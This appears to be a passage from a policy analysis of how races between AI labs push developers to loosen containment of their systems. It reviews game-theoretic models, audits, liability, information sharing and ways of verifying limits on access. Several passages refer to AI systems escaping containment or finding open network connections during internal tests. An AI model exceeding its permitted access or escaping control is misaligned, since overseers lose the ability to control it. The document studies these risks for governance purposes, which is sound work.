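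Simply comparing developers' decisions before and after a rival's release could be misleading. Developers often know roughly when a rival will release a model, so they may act in advance. They also need to grant new access when they have a new model of their own, which often comes out close to a rival's. For example, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 is dated one day before the release of its o3 model, so the company may have been preparing for its own launch rather than responding to a rival's.

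A better study would examine how a developer responds when a rival unexpectedly takes the lead in one field. If a rival's release took the lead in programming but not in biology, for example, researchers could compare the access that the developer then gave its programming agents with the access it gave its biology agents. A general change in the company's attitude to risk should affect both, so if the developer loosened access only for programming, or loosened it more there, that would suggest a response to the rival, provided that the two kinds of access had followed similar trends before the release. Staff would also have to record their reasons for changing access at the time, because they might later give reasons that sound better than the real ones.

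Even a complete record from one company might be too small to show whether it loosens limits on access more often after a rival's release. Suppose a developer makes 40 decisions about access each month, and the share that loosen a limit rises from the usual 50% to 60% in the month after a close rival's release. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 385 decisions from such months, which means about ten releases, and another 385 from ordinary months. On Epoch's scores, only four rival models matched a leading OpenAI model between November 2025 and May 2026, which would supply 160 decisions. Decisions made in the same month also tend to share causes, so researchers would need even more decisions, probably from several companies.

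No developer appears to have published such a record. The dates of policy changes are public but too few to support a conclusion. For instance, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect 19 days after Anthropic and OpenAI released almost equally capable models on the same day. That timing fits the idea that a close race weakens commitments, but Anthropic must have begun such a large rewrite well before those releases.

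Anthropic's risk reports contain more about internal access. The company promises one every three to six months, and outside reviewers see some of them with few redactions. The reports are still too infrequent to track a two-month lead, which could be gained and lost between reports. Any detailed records are held inside the companies.

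## What would reduce the pressure to loosen containment?

An enforced limit on every developer would probably reduce the pressure most, because no developer would fall behind by obeying it. Audits, liability and better information about rivals could help too. But most proposals deal with how fast companies develop AI or when they release it, and few address what a system may access. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, works out what a common rule might achieve in an imagined race between three companies.

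### A race with a prize and a shared hazard

Gan's race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, a lab devotes 50% to capability and 5% to safety, and finishes in 18 months. Its computing power doubles every six months regardless of how the lab divides it.

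Safety knowledge accumulates, so a year of safety research at the usual 5% cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab is therefore better prepared for each new level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. In the baseline, the preparation reduces the danger more than the extra time adds to it.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all. Otherwise, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a lab's chances of winning it. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time.

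Gan adds up the monthly risk into a cumulative hazard H, so that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A common rule that serves the labs jointly would add another month of delay whenever this lowers H by at least the monthly discount rate r. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by every lab would lower H by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ is the decisiveness of the race and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the harm it causes. The other term is the advantage of getting ahead. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

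The model covers speed, but the same reasoning applies to containment that slows research. Suppose a lab could lower the cumulative hazard by 0.01 by isolating its best system, but this would delay the lab by a month. Better odds of survival would raise its expected payoff by about 1%, but the delay would reduce that payoff by about 2.75%, so the lab would leave the system connected. If all three labs isolated their systems together, each would gain about 3% from the lower hazard and lose only 0.25% from the delay.

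### What the race adds to the risk

These are Gan's main results:

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

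After 69 months of doubling, each lab has about 2,900 times as much computing power, so even a research share of 0.06% amounts to more than three times the computing power a racing lab used for research at the start. The wait would be longer if investors stopped buying chips because AI was improving so slowly. A rule that allowed only one year of delay may be easier to imagine, but it would still leave a 47% risk.

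The contest for the prize accounts for much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on which change is made first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If each lab must first count all the harm it causes, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

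All of these numbers describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose κ to produce that split. The model therefore shows how decisive the race must be if competition explains that speed, but not whether it does.

The result also depends on how dangerous AI development is. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, labs would go faster than the assumed speed even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, but these are for AI development in general, which should be less dangerous than a race at full speed.

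### One careful lab or a common rule

A single lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In the baseline, if one lab holds back and the other two respond, the results are:

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all do | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
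| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab almost stops, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Its rivals slow down a little because they are now more likely to win, though with a smaller prize they might speed up. The lower risk substantially benefits everyone except the lab that almost stopped, which is left worse off.

A voluntary promise by all three labs would not last in this model, since each could gain by breaking it. A binding rule raises other problems. Labs that agree on a pace of research may face questions under competition law, and critics warn that government limits could protect the companies already in front.

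Gan's rule limits the computing power that labs use for research, but not their systems' access to networks, money or people. It could increase the pressure to loosen containment, because a lab barred from using more computing power can still try to move faster by letting its agents work with fewer approvals. A common rule for containment would have to specify the access it restricts, for example by applying OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training to every developer.

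### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, keep an internal team to check that those controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and sets no limit on speed and no fixed limit on access.

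Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by going faster. If audits led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The risk would then fall to 53.6%. With the same share for safety, a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

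Labs also speed up in response to better safety research. If that research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once the labs sped up. The audits would still be worth having in both cases. The model also leaves out the chance that an auditor finds an open connection before an AI does, which may be the audits' most direct benefit for containment.

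Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can examine its unreleased systems, are better placed to find such a connection. They could see which permissions the company's agents have and whether staff follow the rules. Even if they reported only to the company, they could have helped with the configuration errors behind several of the 2026 incidents.

To change the incentive to race, however, evaluators would also have to tell rivals or a regulator whether the company was keeping to its limits. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer. Evaluators could shorten that period without revealing trade secrets, for example by certifying that no agent had unsupervised internet access in a given week. An evaluator would do little to reassure rivals if the company could dismiss it or if it had to keep every finding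 confidential.

### Sharing research findings

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the three labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule by choice. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all three AIs at once, so the lab would be exposed to all of the danger it added.

Publication removes the reason to race only if it is complete and immediate. A delay gives the discoverer a head start, and research kept private brings that reason back. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could use the findings without publishing their own.

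Sharing discoveries between labs addresses the pace of research and doesn't directly limit AI agents' access, but it would weaken one motive for loosening that access. A lab would gain no lead by giving its research agents internet access if rivals received every discovery the agents made. It could still profit by giving more freedom to agents that serve customers. Publishing methods of attack might also help people misuse AI, so sharing suits some findings much better than others.

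### Liability and a shared prize

Liability could make a developer pay for danger that competition leads it to ignore. In Tan's model, as explained earlier, the harm from a shared catastrophe does not deter either player from deploying. Suppose the AI costs I to launch, is safe with probability p, and, if safe, is worth V to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other player. A player then deploys once pV exceeds I, however large the harm D that a catastrophe would do to each player.

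Suppose p = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 20. A player deploys when V reaches 1.25, although it expects a loss until V reaches 6.25. If we count the harm to both players, deployment isn't worthwhile until V reaches 11.25. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the top of that range from 6.25 to 11.25 and leaves the bottom at 1.25.

Tan finds that charging only the deploying player for an unsafe AI, at twice the cost of global ruin (2D, or 40 in this example), delays deployment until V reaches 11.25. No company could pay that much, and nobody could collect it afterwards. Tan therefore expects liability to work best for smaller disasters, and proposes that developers put up a deposit and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

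A penalty for deploying without a certificate could be much smaller than 2D. The charge of 40 applies only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a probability of 20%, so a certain loss of 8 would make a developer equally reluctant to deploy. This makes the proposal more practical than it appears from the charge of 40, if the certificate is hard to obtain for a dangerous system.

Guaranteeing the loser 44% of the prize would also delay deployment until V reached 11.25. That share is far more than a token donation, and a developer that expected total dominance might not keep its promise.

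Tan's model covers deployment but not an AI's escape during an internal test. A regulator could extend the deposit to containment by making a developer forfeit it whenever an inspector found unauthorised access, even if the access had caused no harm.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Some people doubt that agreements can work because they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing, each player gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to keep a promise to hold back unless it is enforced.

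Racing alone may be worse than mutual restraint. Suppose victory is worth W, catastrophe is worth −C, and a world in which nobody builds the AI is worth 0. If building it causes a catastrophe with probability q, racing alone is worth (1 − q)W − qC, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + C). If C is nine times W, racing alone is worse than restraint when the probability of catastrophe is above 10%.

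Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. The harm from losing to a rival affects how dangerous it feels to trust the rival, but it does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses to a rival when both hold back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan objects that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas a player already in a race expects its rival to continue. The two positions are compatible because mutual racing is also stable in a stag hunt, so players who are already racing each need some reason to believe that the other will stop.

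*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but called an enforceable agreement very hard to achieve.

Even if the race as a whole is a stag hunt, each small step in loosening containment could be a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that loosens one permission might add a risk of only 1% and still win much of the prize from a rival that kept its limits.

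### When better information helps

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a dangerous technology until they choose to stop permanently. Stopping ends the risk from further development, and a firm keeps the profits from what it has already built. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival made no further progress. If that information is delayed too long, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

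In one example, disaster would occur after an average of one unit of time if the firms kept racing. Racing forever becomes self-enforcing only if a firm takes more than 15 units on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Even slow news is enough to prevent this because surviving is worth so much more than racing.

The problem is harder if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at only 10%. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these outcomes for two firms that are in fact willing:

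| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 units | Both may stop immediately, or both may race forever |
| 1.25 units | Both race forever |
| Less than about 0.83 units | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can therefore do harm if the delay is still too long. At a delay of 1.25 units, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop at the same time, so neither stops. At shorter delays, it makes sense for a firm to stop first because a willing rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could fail for this reason if trust did not also increase.

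According to Tan, reliable monitoring reassures a leader whose rival is far behind, but a lagging player that sees its rival about to finish may rush to deploy an unsafe AI. Tan suggests combining verification with a guaranteed share of the prize.

Both models assume that the choice to stop or deploy is permanent. But a developer can restore an agent's internet access in minutes, so a rival would need to keep checking that access was still off.

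### How could anyone verify a limit on access?

Some limits leave much clearer evidence than others:

| Limit | What an inspector could check | What the inspector might miss |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | Cables, firewall settings and attempts to connect from inside | An unknown flaw, or a connection opened between visits |
| A cap on computing power | Chips, electricity use and records of jobs | Computing power rented elsewhere |
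| Human approval for risky actions | Permission settings and approval logs | Staff who approve requests without reading them |
| A spending limit | Accounts and payment records | Purchases that employees make on the system's advice |

A rule on an AI's connections or computing power is easier to enforce than a rule on how much staff rely on its advice. But strict checks on only the more visible limits could encourage developers to loosen the others.

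Random inspections are also likely to miss short breaches. If an inspector has a 1-in-14 chance of arriving on any given day, a forbidden connection has an 89% chance of being discovered if it stays open for 30 days, but only a 20% chance if it stays open for three. Logs that the developer cannot alter would help catch short breaches.

The less likely a breach is to be discovered, the larger the penalty must be. In Gan's baseline, finishing a month earlier is worth nearly 3% of a lab's expected payoff. If a breach saved a month and had a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be about 14% of that payoff to remove the gain. If the chance of discovery were 89%, a penalty of about 3% would be enough.

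### Should the leader try to get further ahead?

Another way to ease the pressure would be to give the leader more time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends that the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI capability. To do this, they would tighten controls on chip exports and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models. Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster.

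Anthropic argues that companies in a close race would release models without prudent safety tests, and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also expects safety talks with China to go better if the United States is well ahead. As evidence that it matters who leads, Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

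Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race anyway, but they think such certainty is implausible and prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. Their criticism applies most clearly to a leader that gives up precautions to move faster. Export controls could widen the lead without loosening the leader's containment, but a rival with fewer chips might respond by giving its own systems riskier access.

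Confidence in one's own safety can also speed up a race, and if both players believe they are the safer one, both hurry. In Tan's example, suppose a player believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. The five-point difference is worth 1 to the player (0.05 × 20), which cancels the cost of launching. The player would then deploy for any positive prize V instead of waiting for V to reach 1.25.

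Gan's contest formula gives a rough estimate of how much a lead would weaken the leader's incentive to loosen containment. With the baseline numbers and two level rivals, a 12-month lead reduces the leader's competitive gain from finishing another month earlier by only about 16%, while a 24-month lead reduces it by about 48%.

Anthropic's proposal concerns the gap in AI progress between countries. Even if the United States led China by two years, American companies would still compete with one another, often with leads of only about two months. The national lead would reduce the pressure on them to loosen containment only to the extent that they fear Chinese rivals more than each other.
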